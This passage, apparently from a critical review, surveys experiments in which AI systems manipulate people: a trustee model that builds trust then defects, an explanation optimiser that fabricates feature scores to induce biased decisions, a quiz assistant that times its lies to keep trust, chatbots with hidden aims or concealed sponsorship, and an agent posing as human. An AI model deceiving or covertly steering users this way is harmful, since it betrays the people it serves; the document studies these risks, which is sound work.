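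The third task was a money game with ten rounds. In each round, a person playing the investor received 20 units and could send some of them to the adversary, which played the trustee. The experimenter tripled whatever the investor sent, and the adversary then returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled amount. The investor needed a third of that amount back to break even, so a return of 0 or 25% left them with less than if they had kept the money.

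Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary, playing the trustee, to earn as much as possible. It made large repayments at first, cut them sharply once people were investing more, and returned nothing in the last round. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. Confidence tricksters have long built trust and then exploited it, but this program learned the method from data alone. Its higher earnings don't prove that investors lost out overall, because tripling the money can leave both players better off.

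The same method can serve fair aims as well as selfish ones. The researchers trained another adversary to equalise the two players' earnings, and it narrowed the gap in games with 155 people. When someone invested 10 units, the adversary returned about 30% of the tripled amount, leaving each player with roughly 20.

### The choice engineering competition

The task with two squares came from an academic competition. In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) challenged other researchers to place 25 rewards on each of two options so that people would choose one option as often as possible. They wanted to know whether mathematical models of choice ("choice engineering") would do this better than psychological rules of thumb ("choice architecture").

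In the static track, teams fixed all 50 rewards in advance, and every participant got the same schedule. There are about $6 \times 10^{46}$ possible schedules, so a designer needs a way to narrow the search. In the dynamic track, teams wrote a program that could respond to each person's choices.

Dan and Loewenstein first ran simulations with Q-learners. A simple rule of thumb might be to give all the target's rewards first and all the other option's rewards last. This led the Q-learners to choose the target 55% of the time. A schedule that a computer had optimised for Q-learners raised this to 64%, but one optimised for a different model of choice achieved only 53%, so optimising for the wrong model can work less well than following a rule of thumb.

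The organisers then tested the entries on more than 3,000 people, assigning more participants to the schedules that were doing well. According to Technion UK's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the winning static schedule used a model called CATIE (Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration). It combines several habits, including repeating the last choice, following a recent trend and preferring whatever brought the most reward in similar circumstances. The schedule's designers used the model to work out in advance where rewards would most influence someone with those habits. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, concluded that choice engineering was the most successful approach.

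The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. Technion UK reports that the CATIE schedule significantly outperformed those based on intuition. But *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the competitors, reports that his team's best intuitive schedule achieved about 64%, not significantly different from the winner's score. That schedule put the target's rewards early and delayed many of the other option's rewards. It also placed some of the other option's rewards where people had probably just won on the target, since people seldom switch after a win.

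The highest score in either track also came from intuition. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes RaCaS, an adaptive algorithm that led people to choose the target 69.8% of the time. The paper's reported differences imply a score of about 65% for the static winner. RaCaS could respond to each person's choices, so comparing these scores isn't a fair test of intuition against models. In a separate experiment, Dezfouli and colleagues' adaptive neural network achieved almost the same result as RaCaS. In this task, then, an algorithm designed by intuition worked about as well as one based on a good model, and adapting to the individual probably helped both.

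### Ten trials of RaCaS by hand

RaCaS stands for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick". Colleagues who tried its designers' earlier schedules kept saying they had worked out the logic, so the designers built an algorithm that gives people a pattern to discover.

For the first 11 trials, the algorithm rewards every second choice of the target. It then rewards every third choice, then every fourth and then every fifth, before the interval shortens again towards the end. Choosing the other option interrupts the pattern. After the opening trials, the algorithm assigns rewards to the other option mostly on trials when the target is also due a reward, and assigns the rest at the end.

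The next table shows a simplified run from the stage when every third choice is rewarded. The person tries the other option once, on trial 18.

| Trial | Choice | Reward on target | Reward on other option | Result the person sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Target | No | No | Nothing |
| 13 | Target | No | No | Nothing |
| 14 | Target | Yes | Yes | Win |
| 15 | Target | No | No | Nothing |
| 16 | Target | No | No | Nothing |
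| 17 | Target | Yes | Yes | Win |
| 18 | Other | No | No | Nothing |
| 19 | Target | No | No | Nothing |
| 20 | Target | No | No | Nothing |
| 21 | Target | Yes | Yes | Win |

Each option had a reward on three of ten trials. But the person chose the target nine times and won three times, and chose the other option once and didn't win, so the target seems to give a reward 33% of the time and the other option never. Someone who chose the other option on trial 14 would have won, but people were unlikely to switch then because anyone who had spotted the pattern expected the reward to be on the target.

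The person's preference for the target is sensible given what they saw. They wrongly assume that the rewards don't depend on their own choices, but that assumption is usually safe. Like Goldacre reading the published reboxetine trials, they see filtered evidence and have no reason to suspect it. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the algorithm changed people's choices, but much weaker evidence that it made them reason badly.

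It did cost them a little money, because they missed chances to win more by switching at the right times. Preferring the target wasn't a loss in itself, since each option had 25 rewards and someone who always chose the same one would win exactly 25. Putting two rewards on the same trial also wastes one, since a person can collect only one. In the table, nobody could have won more than three of the six rewards.

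| | Chose each option 40–60% of the time | Favoured one option more strongly |
|---|---|---|
| RaCaS | 28.0 rewards | 24.6 rewards |
| All other schedules | 30.6 rewards | 28.6 rewards |

The comparison within each row shows only a correlation, because people chose how much to switch. The difference between rows is better evidence, because the organisers assigned people to schedules at random. People under RaCaS won about 25 rewards on average, at least three fewer than people under the other schedules. Each reward was worth only a cent, so the loss was tiny, and people might have explored more if the stakes had been higher.

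The effect also varied between people. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report a standardised effect of 1.16, which means individual scores had a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. If the scores followed a bell curve, roughly one person in eight would have chosen the other option more often than the target.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues think people were attracted to the regular pattern itself, although they can't tell whether this was because it was predictable or because it gave people a feeling of control. But RaCaS also hid the other option's rewards, and that alone could have produced much of the preference. A better test would hide the rewards equally well from two groups but give only one a regular pattern.

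### Detecting a rigged schedule

A participant can't easily tell that a program is steering them, because they see only their own results. George, Iyer and colleagues proposed looking for signs of steering in records of people's choices in *Attractor Inversion* (2026). They fitted much smaller networks, with four memory units, to behaviour in the two-option and response-inhibition tasks. They then calculated the networks' fixed points, the preferences a simulated person would settle on if the same result kept recurring.

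For repeated failures to win on one option, the fixed point moved from −0.24 under ordinary conditions to +1.11 under the adversary. If these figures are log-odds, the chance of choosing a particular option rose from about 44% to 75%. George and colleagues report in another summary of the work that responses to winning did not change significantly in this task. The pattern fits the adversary's tactic of rewarding people generously at first and then only occasionally. After this, a person may stop treating a missing reward as a reason to switch.

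George and colleagues suggest that an auditor could fit such a network to each user's records and flag anyone whose fixed point has moved outside the normal range. The auditor would need the platform's records and a good idea of what is normal. A change in behaviour also wouldn't prove manipulation, since users might respond similarly to an improved product.

They also report that a person's fixed points at the start predicted how much the adversary affected them (correlation −0.60). The people who resisted, about 36%, had started out nearly indifferent between the options. But if the researchers measured the effect as a change from the starting point, random error alone would produce some negative correlation, because someone whose starting value was too low by chance would tend to show a larger rise afterwards. The method needs a test on new people before anyone uses it to identify who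 is at risk.

### Images altered to mislead people

The best-known attacks of this type are on image-recognition programs. An attacker makes small changes to a photograph's pixels, calculated to make the program misclassify it. Some of these changes also affect people. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports that altered images, shown for only about 70 milliseconds, biased viewers towards the category the attacker had chosen. The bias was statistically significant when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, also found that subtle changes can influence people.

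In *Human Decisions on Targeted and Non-Targeted Adversarial Samples*, Harding, Rajivan and colleagues gave people unlimited time to identify handwritten digits. One method of altering the images reduced accuracy from 96.8% to 94.2%, and another reduced it from 97.8% to 82.7%. The second method changed the images far more and wasn't aimed at any particular wrong answer, so the larger drop may only show that heavily distorted digits are hard to read.

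Further experiments, in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, cast doubt on how far people and machines see altered images alike. When the experiments controlled for factors such as the choice of images and the available answers, people agreed with the machine's wrong label at close to chance level. Much of the earlier agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as colour. These studies give little reason to think altered images could change a considered decision.

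### False explanations from an AI adviser

In the reward tasks, the controller set every outcome and people had no other source of information. A shop has less control, because it can't decide whether a rival's product will work on the day a customer tries it. A game or a delivery app comes closer to the controller's position, because one company sets the bonuses and their timing, but its users can share what they learn with each other. Companies also don't have to reward every option equally, so they can often get the choice they want by paying more for it. Other experiments have used learner models in settings where people have a real question to answer.

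Li and Yin's *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants did one of four tasks. They judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a piece of text was biased, or whether a piece of text was toxic. An AI system gave them a recommendation and explained it by scoring each fact or word. The score was positive if the fact or word counted towards "yes" and negative if it counted towards "no".

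Li and Yin first collected decisions from 42 to 80 people per task and fitted a small neural network to them. Given a case, a recommendation and a set of scores, the network predicted the person's decision correctly 65% to 79% of the time. The researchers then replaced the real explanations with false ones. They started from random scores and adjusted them step by step to solve

$$\min_{e'}\; L\big(H(x, y_m, e'),\, \hat{y}\big) \qquad \text{subject to } \text{sign}\Big(\sum_i e'_i\Big) = y_m$$

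where $x$ is the case, $y_m$ is the AI system's recommendation (1 for "yes" and −1 for "no"), $e'$ is the set of false scores and $\hat{y}$ is the decision the researchers want. $H$ is the network's prediction of what the person will decide, and $L$ measures how far it is from $\hat{y}$. The condition on the right means that the scores must still add up to support the recommendation.

In an invented example, the AI system recommends "over $50,000" for a woman, with real scores of +0.5 for her occupation, +0.3 for her education and −0.1 for her working hours. A false explanation might give −0.6 for occupation, −0.2 for education and +0.9 for marital status. The total of +0.1 still supports the recommendation, but marital status is the only reason in its favour and looks weak, so the participant may reject the recommendation.

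The researchers aimed to make people treat groups unequally, for example by judging men to be high earners and women to be low earners. They measured the gap between groups in false positives, such as wrongly judging someone to be a high earner, and the gap in false negatives. Across four tasks, this gave eight comparisons with people who saw real explanations. The false explanations clearly widened the false-positive gap for income and reoffending, and the false-negative gap for biased text. There was weaker evidence that they widened the false-positive gap for toxic text.

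Chance alone would be unlikely to produce three clear results out of eight, and these results show that the manipulation can make decisions worse by a known standard. They don't fully support Li and Yin's conclusion that people are "easily" influenced. People rated the false explanations about as useful and transparent as the real ones, and Li and Yin take this to mean that people noticed nothing wrong. However, each participant saw only one kind of explanation and had nothing to compare it with.

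Li and Yin also used false explanations to help people. They chose target decisions by combining human and AI judgements, and the combination was usually more accurate than either alone. The explanations improved people's accuracy in three of the four tasks. In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, this is a good outcome reached through process harm, because the reasons people were given were invented.

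### A teammate that lies at the right moment

The richest setting so far is a team quiz in *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), in which 25 teams of three students answered 25 trivia questions with an AI assistant. After answering alone, the students saw one another's answers and the assistant's, discussed them, and divided points among the three students and the assistant according to whom they trusted. The team's score was the points it had given to those who were right.

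For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time. After that, it used a model of how the team's trust would change to decide when to lie. A lie that fooled the team would lower the team's score, but each lie the team discovered would reduce the assistant's later influence. When it lied, it backed the answer of the student who had been most accurate so far, if that student was wrong, which made the false answer more believable.

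The researchers tested two models of trust. One came from psychological theory and used a simple count of the assistant's successes and failures. The other was a neural network fitted to data from teams. Scores fell when attacks used either model, but only the fall with the neural network was statistically significant. The neural network attack also did significantly more damage than the one based on theory, which suggests that predicting trust well made the lies more harmful.

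It is harder to say how much of the total damage came from the timing of the lies. Musaffar and colleagues compared each team's later rounds with its own first ten, and no team kept an honest assistant throughout, so tiredness or harder questions could also have lowered the later scores. An assistant that lied at random would probably have done some damage too, and comparing it with the strategic one would show what the planning added.

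The teams gradually gave fewer points to the assistant's answers, but by then they had already lost points. They didn't learn to give more to their best player. The attack also depends on finding out who was right after every round, which is seldom possible in real work because results are often late or ambiguous. Musaffar and colleagues think these limits make the attack largely ineffective outside the laboratory.

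## Conversations designed to steer a decision

The lying quiz assistant relied on a separate model of the team's trust. A chatbot can steer people without such a model if its operator gives it a hidden aim. Researchers have tested this in conversations about shopping, personal problems, investments, health supplements and public policy.

### Advisers that promote a bad option

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to make three decisions each with the help of an AI agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half made financial decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and half made emotional ones, such as how to respond to criticism at work. Participants played an imaginary user whose situation and needs the researchers had described.

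The researchers designed four options for each decision, one best and three harmful. In the financial decisions, one harmful option was modelled on online scams and was a suspiciously cheap product with few or no reviews. Another had needless features and cost more than the user's budget. The third looked cheap but needed a subscription that eventually took the cost over budget. In the emotional decisions, the best option was to tackle the problem actively, and the others were to withdraw, vent or blame oneself.

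Participants rated the options out of 10, talked to an agent for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again. The neutral agent had instructions to help the user. A manipulative agent had hidden instructions to promote one of the harmful options. It would score 100 points for succeeding, 50 if the user came to prefer another harmful option, and none if the user preferred the best one. A third agent had the same instructions as the manipulative agent, plus a list of 11 psychological tactics, including flattery, false urgency and guilt.

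| Change in the top-rated option | Neutral agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: moved to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: moved to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral agent's harmful financial moves, but 28.3% fits its detailed results.) These differences are large, at about 30 percentage points. However, a move from one harmful option to another counts as a harmful move, so some of these people were no worse off than before.

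There was also no group that made the decisions without an agent, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the benefit of good advice. The ratings help to separate the two. In the financial decisions, participants' average rating of the best option rose by 1.0 point after they talked to the neutral agent. It fell by 0.6 after they talked to the agent with a hidden aim, or by 1.3 if that agent also had the list of tactics. In the emotional decisions, it rose by 1.0 with the neutral agent but fell by only 0.2 or 0.3 with the manipulative agents, which mostly made the harmful option look better.

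The financial results are good evidence of worse judgement, because many people came to prefer products that exceeded a budget they had just read. They are weaker evidence of what people would do with their own money, since participants may not have cared much about an imaginary person's budget. The standard for judging the emotional decisions is less certain, because although research links active coping with better mental health on average, walking away from a quarrel is sometimes wise.

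Few people complained about the agents, and 76% to 87% of those who had talked to a manipulative one called it helpful. In the financial decisions, 13% of people whose agent had only a hidden aim mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, as did 29% of those whose agent also had the tactics. In the emotional decisions, the figures were 8% and 10%. People weren't asked about this directly, so more may have been suspicious.

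Teaching the agent psychological tactics therefore made no visible difference to people's choices and may have made the agent easier to catch. But the experiment was too small to be conclusive. For financial decisions, the 95% confidence interval for the tactics' effect runs from about 14 percentage points fewer harmful moves to about 11 points more. The interval would be wider if it accounted for each person making three decisions.

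The agent without the list also had tactics to draw on. It was instructed to consider the user's beliefs, emotions and personality before choosing a strategy, and GPT-4o had presumably learned about flattery and urgency from its training data. The comparison shows only that a list of techniques adds little when a model can already persuade people.

### Nine studies of policy, money and health

Akbulut and colleagues ran much larger experiments with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Their nine studies included 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their position on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and gave their position again.

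In the policy studies, people considered whether to support a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a stable fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they compared two invented supplements, one stronger and the other with fewer risks.

A third of participants learned about the subject by turning over on-screen cards that all favoured one side. In the policy studies, the cards gave six arguments for the proposal or six against it. In the finance studies, they gave three points in favour of one fund and three criticisms of the other, and in the health studies, they gave three good reviews of one supplement and three bad reviews of its rival. The other participants had at least five exchanges with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side.

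The researchers gave the model two versions of its instructions. In one, they told it to use specific manipulative cues. In the other, they gave it the goal, said nothing about using such cues, and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. There were eight cues in all:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- blaming or maligning an outside group
- making people doubt the sources around them
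- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

For people who started out neutral or on the side the model was promoting, the researchers recorded whether they moved at least halfway from their starting point to the end of the scale. For those who started on the other side, they recorded whether they crossed the midpoint. Everyone could then act on their view by signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser. They could also give up part of their bonus to donate to a campaign, invest in their chosen funds or try the supplement.

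The next table gives the odds ratios for each outcome compared with reading the cards. A dagger marks ratios whose 95% confidence interval excludes 1.

| Outcome | Model's instructions | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened their view | Use cues | 1.46† | 4.76† | 1.04 |
| | Goal only | 1.39† | 3.53† | 0.73† |
| Changed sides | Use cues | 2.10† | 3.44† | 1.42† |
| | Goal only | 1.83† | 3.05† | 0.79 |
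| Signed or asked for advice | Use cues | 1.34† | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| | Goal only | 1.25† | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Gave up money | Use cues | 1.25 | 1.52† | 1.16 |
| | Goal only | 1.25 | 1.38† | 1.02 |

The model seems to have been far more persuasive about finance than about health. King (2026) reports in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's summary of the work, that the model was least effective on health. However, the percentages behind the odds ratios suggest another explanation for part of the gap.

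| Outcome | Subject | Cards | Goal only | Use cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened their view | Policy | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| | Finance | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| | Health | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Changed sides | Policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| | Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| | Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

When instructed to use cues, the model strengthened people's views less often in finance (49%) than in health (59%). The odds ratio is much higher in finance because the finance cards strengthened hardly anyone's view, while the health cards worked about as well as the model. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have found the health cards more convincing because they looked like reviews from ordinary users. The model was more successful in finance at getting people to change sides, so the subject made some difference, but the odds ratios exaggerate it.

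People's actions changed less than their stated views. In the finance studies, the share who invested part of their bonus rose from 52% with the cards to 60% with the goal-only model and 62% with the model told to use cues. In the policy studies, the share who donated rose from 12% to about 15%, a difference that chance could explain. Moving a slider costs no money, so a large change on the scale doesn't mean that a person would pay to act on it.

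The results also varied by country, with Indian participants differing significantly from the British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their views on policy and health but more likely to commit money. A result from one country may therefore not hold in another.

These studies show that a conversation can sway people more than one-sided reading, but they don't show that people decided badly. Neither supplement was clearly better, cautious and bold investing can both be reasonable, and people disagree about facial recognition for good reasons. The funds and supplements were also fictitious, so nobody could lose savings or suffer side effects.

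### What manipulative tactics add

Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to look for the eight cues in the policy conversations. It detected at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for cues and in 8.8% when they didn't. If cues appeared independently from one reply to the next, about 84% of five-reply conversations with those instructions would contain at least one cue, compared with 37% of the others. Yet the share of people who changed sides on policy was only 3 percentage points higher with the instructions, and the difference was not statistically significant.

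Across all the studies, explicit instructions to manipulate made a significant difference in three of 12 comparisons. They led more people to strengthen their views on finance and on health, and more people to change sides on health. They made no significant difference to whether people signed, sought advice or gave up money.

Still, the model with explicit instructions did at least slightly better in all 12 comparisons. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because the same people appear in several of them, but such a consistent pattern suggests that the instructions gave a small advantage that most of the individual tests were too weak to confirm.

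The large difference in health may have come from how knowledgeable the model seemed rather than from the cues. Participants there found the goal-only model repetitive and not very knowledgeable, and the researchers think its safety training may have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. People rated the model as more knowledgeable when it had explicit instructions, which could have made it more persuasive whether or not it used fear or guilt.

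People were less likely to change their views in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to where it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources. These are only correlations, and the model may have turned to fear and guilt when people were already resisting. The correlations for individual cues are also unreliable because the automatic judge was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set of difficult ones.

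*When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects from tactics such as appeals to authority, urgency and popularity. The researchers showed 120 people AI replies with and without such tactics. On a vulnerability index from 0 to 1, people scored 0.22 with neutral replies and between 0.46 and 0.58 with replies that used these tactics. However, the researchers devised the index themselves by combining compliance, trust and emotional reaction. An urgent message could raise the score just by provoking emotion, so the result is weak evidence of how well people decided.

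This evidence suggests that most of the effect comes from one-sided argument in conversation, and that tactics add a little in some settings. A conversation has an advantage over a card because the model can answer the particular doubt holding someone back. If a participant worries about losing money in the risky fund, the model can describe the fund's growth prospects and never mention that many of its companies make no profit. It can do this using only true statements, without appealing to guilt or creating false urgency.

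Counting manipulative phrases is therefore a poor way to measure how much a chatbot influences people. A filter that removed every appeal to fear or guilt would reduce process harm but might leave the outcome almost unchanged. Participants aren't good judges of one-sidedness either. People in the policy studies rated how balanced and objective the models were on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.7 for the goal-only model and 3.5 for the model told to use cues.

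### Books with a hidden sponsor

Advertising is a likely use for this kind of steering, because a company that offers a free chatbot can charge sellers to recommend their products. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how well such steering works on 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Participants chose a book to keep from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles, using either a search page or a chatbot. The chatbot ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

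When someone asked for a type of book, the chatbot received the five closest matches, and the system randomly marked one of them as sponsored. The search page also marked a fifth of its results as sponsored and put them at the top. Because the choice was random, sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others, and someone choosing without influence would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

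| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the average share of correct answers when people named the books they thought the system had promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

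Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference unless the chatbot tried to persuade. Measured against a chatbot that used neutral descriptions, the persuasion rate was 47%, or 19% when the chatbot was instructed to hide what it was doing. The effect did not differ significantly among the five models, so it doesn't depend on one company's product.

Only 22% of people noticed any bias in the chatbot that was told to persuade, and 15% noticed it when the chatbot was also told to hide its bias. Those who noticed were usually right about which books it was promoting. The warning and labels lowered the share choosing a sponsored book by just under 6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues ran the labelled and concealed versions about two weeks after the others, so comparisons between these versions and the ordinary persuasive chatbot are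 slightly less reliable than comparisons within one experiment.

The chatbots seldom used outright false claims to promote sponsored books. They described these books with superlatives and used, on average, 67 more words than for the other books. They described the other books flatly and added warnings and caveats. Outright false claims were only 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books.

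Caveats about rival books best predicted success, followed by flat descriptions and then by tailoring the pitch to the reader. Because the researchers didn't assign these techniques at random, they can't be sure which ones caused the effect, but the pattern fits the DeepMind results. A reader who asks for a thriller and gets a long description of one book and a sentence on each of four others is seeing a selection of facts, much as Goldacre did with the reboxetine trials.

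It is less clear that anyone got a worse book. After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. In each group, between 30% and 39% kept it, and no two groups differed significantly. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots genuinely convinced participants.

That seems too strong, because the average book cost $7.40 and most people in every group preferred a dollar. Many participants probably didn't care much which book they got, which may be why they were easy to steer. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. Most people who wanted their book still wanted it after learning how they had come to choose it.

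The experiment therefore gives strong evidence of steering but little evidence of harm. In a real shop, sponsors would not be chosen at random. If the sellers who paid most had the highest profit margins, customers would tend to end up with poorer value. The experiment also can't show how the effect would change with an expensive purchase, which people would probably check more carefully.

### Long confidence frauds

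Some people make ruinous decisions after long conversations with someone who has a hidden aim. In 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 23,159 complaints of confidence and romance fraud, with reported losses of $929 million, and 72,984 complaints of investment fraud, with reported losses of $8.6 billion (IC3, 2026). The average reported loss per complaint was about $40,000 for confidence and romance fraud and $118,000 for investment fraud, though a few huge losses could have raised these averages considerably.

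Most of the investment losses, $7.2 billion, came from cryptocurrency scams. Gizmodo says the real total is probably far larger because many victims don't tell the FBI. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says these scams are often long-term cons. The official figures don't separate money lost to fraudsters who spent weeks befriending the victim from money lost to quicker schemes.

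Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked inside such operations, mostly victims of human trafficking whom criminal gangs had forced to send the messages. A typical fraud starts with a "wrong number" text or a dating profile. Over weeks or months, the operator sends frequent personal messages, pretends to share the victim's interests and gradually mentions success with investments. A senior operator then takes over and introduces a fake trading site. The victim makes a small investment, sees a profit and can often withdraw real money. The investments then become larger and more urgent, and when the victim tries to withdraw them, the operators demand fees or freeze the account.

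Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary found the same pattern in the money game. Real frauds have no control group, but there is little doubt about the cause, because nobody would send their savings to a fake trading site without the fraud. Victims undoubtedly end up worse off.

It is harder to say how badly the victims reasoned. Someone who has withdrawn money from the site has real evidence that it works, and the fraudster controls almost everything else they see. Victims are usually too trusting of someone they have never met, but much of the damage comes from false evidence that would also mislead a careful person.

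### An AI that builds trust

Fraudsters already use chatbots in this work. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish messages and draft replies. None had heard of a gang automating a whole fraud, and this was partly because forced labour was still cheaper. According to ASIS International, more than 22,000 of the complaints the FBI received in 2025 mentioned AI, and these involved losses of over $893 million.

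Gressel and colleagues tested whether an AI system could build the necessary trust by asking volunteers to text two strangers for at least 15 minutes each per day for a week. Participants thought both were people, but one was an AI agent that made typing errors, delayed its replies and had instructions never to admit it was an AI. The human partners worked at the university and had six hours of training based on fraudsters' methods. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

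The 22 people who finished the study trusted the AI agent more than the human and sent it most of their messages. Ten installed the app the agent suggested, and four installed the one the human suggested. One participant called the agent's companionship "almost addictive".

The result is a useful warning, but the difference is only six people. The AI agent and the human partners also recommended different apps for different reasons. The agent suggested a productivity app and the humans a puzzle, so some people may just have found the productivity app more useful. Real fraudsters have much more practice than the human partners did, and installing a free app is a very small favour compared with handing over savings. The study supports the claim that an AI agent can keep up a convincing friendship for a week, but not that it could persuade 46% of the people it talked to to hand over their savings.

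### Why victims are not average people

Fraudsters choose whom to spend time on. The insiders told Gressel and colleagues that operators collected details such as a person's job, family and investment experience in the first few conversations, and their team then decided whether to continue. They looked for people who had money and seemed lonely, responsive and trusting, and dropped those who rarely replied, kept expressing doubts or had little money to lose.

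This makes the later conversations look much more powerful than they would be with a random person. Suppose a gang sends a million messages, and 1,000 of the people who receive them could eventually be persuaded to invest. After the early filtering, the gang holds long conversations with 2,000 people, including 900 of the 1,000. It then takes money from 45% of the people it talks to at length, but from only 0.09% of those it contacted. (These numbers are invented, but any filter that works at all will produce a gap of this kind.)

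The official figures have the same problem, because they count only people who lost money and complained. The 23,159 complaints of confidence and romance fraud are about seven per 100,000 people in the United States. Even if the true number of victims were ten times higher, it would be a small share of the population. The share who could be deceived may be much larger, because most people never face a determined fraudster.

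How much people lose to internet crime also depends on how much money they have. *New FBI Report*, from AARP, an American organisation for older people, says that people aged 60 and over reported $7.7 billion of the $20.9 billion lost to all internet crime in 2025. Older people may be easier to deceive, but the figure doesn't prove this because they also tend to have more savings.

Experiments have the opposite bias. Sabour and colleagues excluded people with physical or mental illnesses, for good ethical reasons, and their sessions took about an hour. The sponsored-book experiment took about 11 minutes. Ethics boards would not let researchers befriend lonely people for two months and then ask for their savings. Experiments therefore show how easily ordinary volunteers change their minds when little is at stake, but the evidence of how far some people will go after weeks of attention comes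 from frauds. To estimate how many people could be led to ruin, researchers would need records of what happened to everyone a gang contacted, which only the gangs have.

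## Wrong or one-sided advice and the loss of independent checking

Fraudsters and sales chatbots work towards a chosen outcome, but an adviser with no aim can also make decisions worse just by giving a fluent answer. People who are given an answer may stop asking whether they know enough to answer the question themselves.

### Giving up "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments that tested this with 3,132 people. Everyone got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers picked details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would tend to make up an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

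In one experiment, people working alone declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could click to see the AI system's answer declined 3%. Three later experiments also counted correct answers and paid some participants for accuracy. These participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and lost nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
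|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, no pay | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Advice on request, pay | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Repeat, no pay | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Repeat, pay rule shown with every question | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Advice shown automatically, no pay | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Advice shown automatically, pay | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the first of these experiments, people also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without pay or AI advice, their average confidence was 30 and they were right 28% of the time, so their confidence closely matched their accuracy. With AI advice, their average confidence was 76 and they were right 10% of the time.

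In the same unpaid groups, wrong answers rose from 55% to 89%. About 16 of those 34 percentage points came from questions people would otherwise have declined to answer, and about 18 from questions they would have got right. So some people must have given up a correct answer, or one they could have worked out, for the AI system's wrong one.

Payment made people more careful. They asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and in the repeat on 4.5 instead of 5.3, and those with access to the AI system got more answers right. However, access still reduced refusals by about as much as it did without payment. When advice appeared automatically, the average person would have lost about 39 cents over six questions under the payment rule, compared with about 4 cents for someone with no advice.

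These people ended up worse off, but they didn't necessarily reason badly. Nobody told them that the AI system was almost always wrong, and they had little reason to suspect it. Marcoccia and colleagues found that several leading models often got these questions right, although all of them failed on the hardest one. Someone who gets a clear answer from a source they trust will stop saying "I don't know". The researchers didn't test a search engine or a human adviser giving the same wrong answers, so the experiments can't show that the effect is specific to AI.

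### Puzzles people could check

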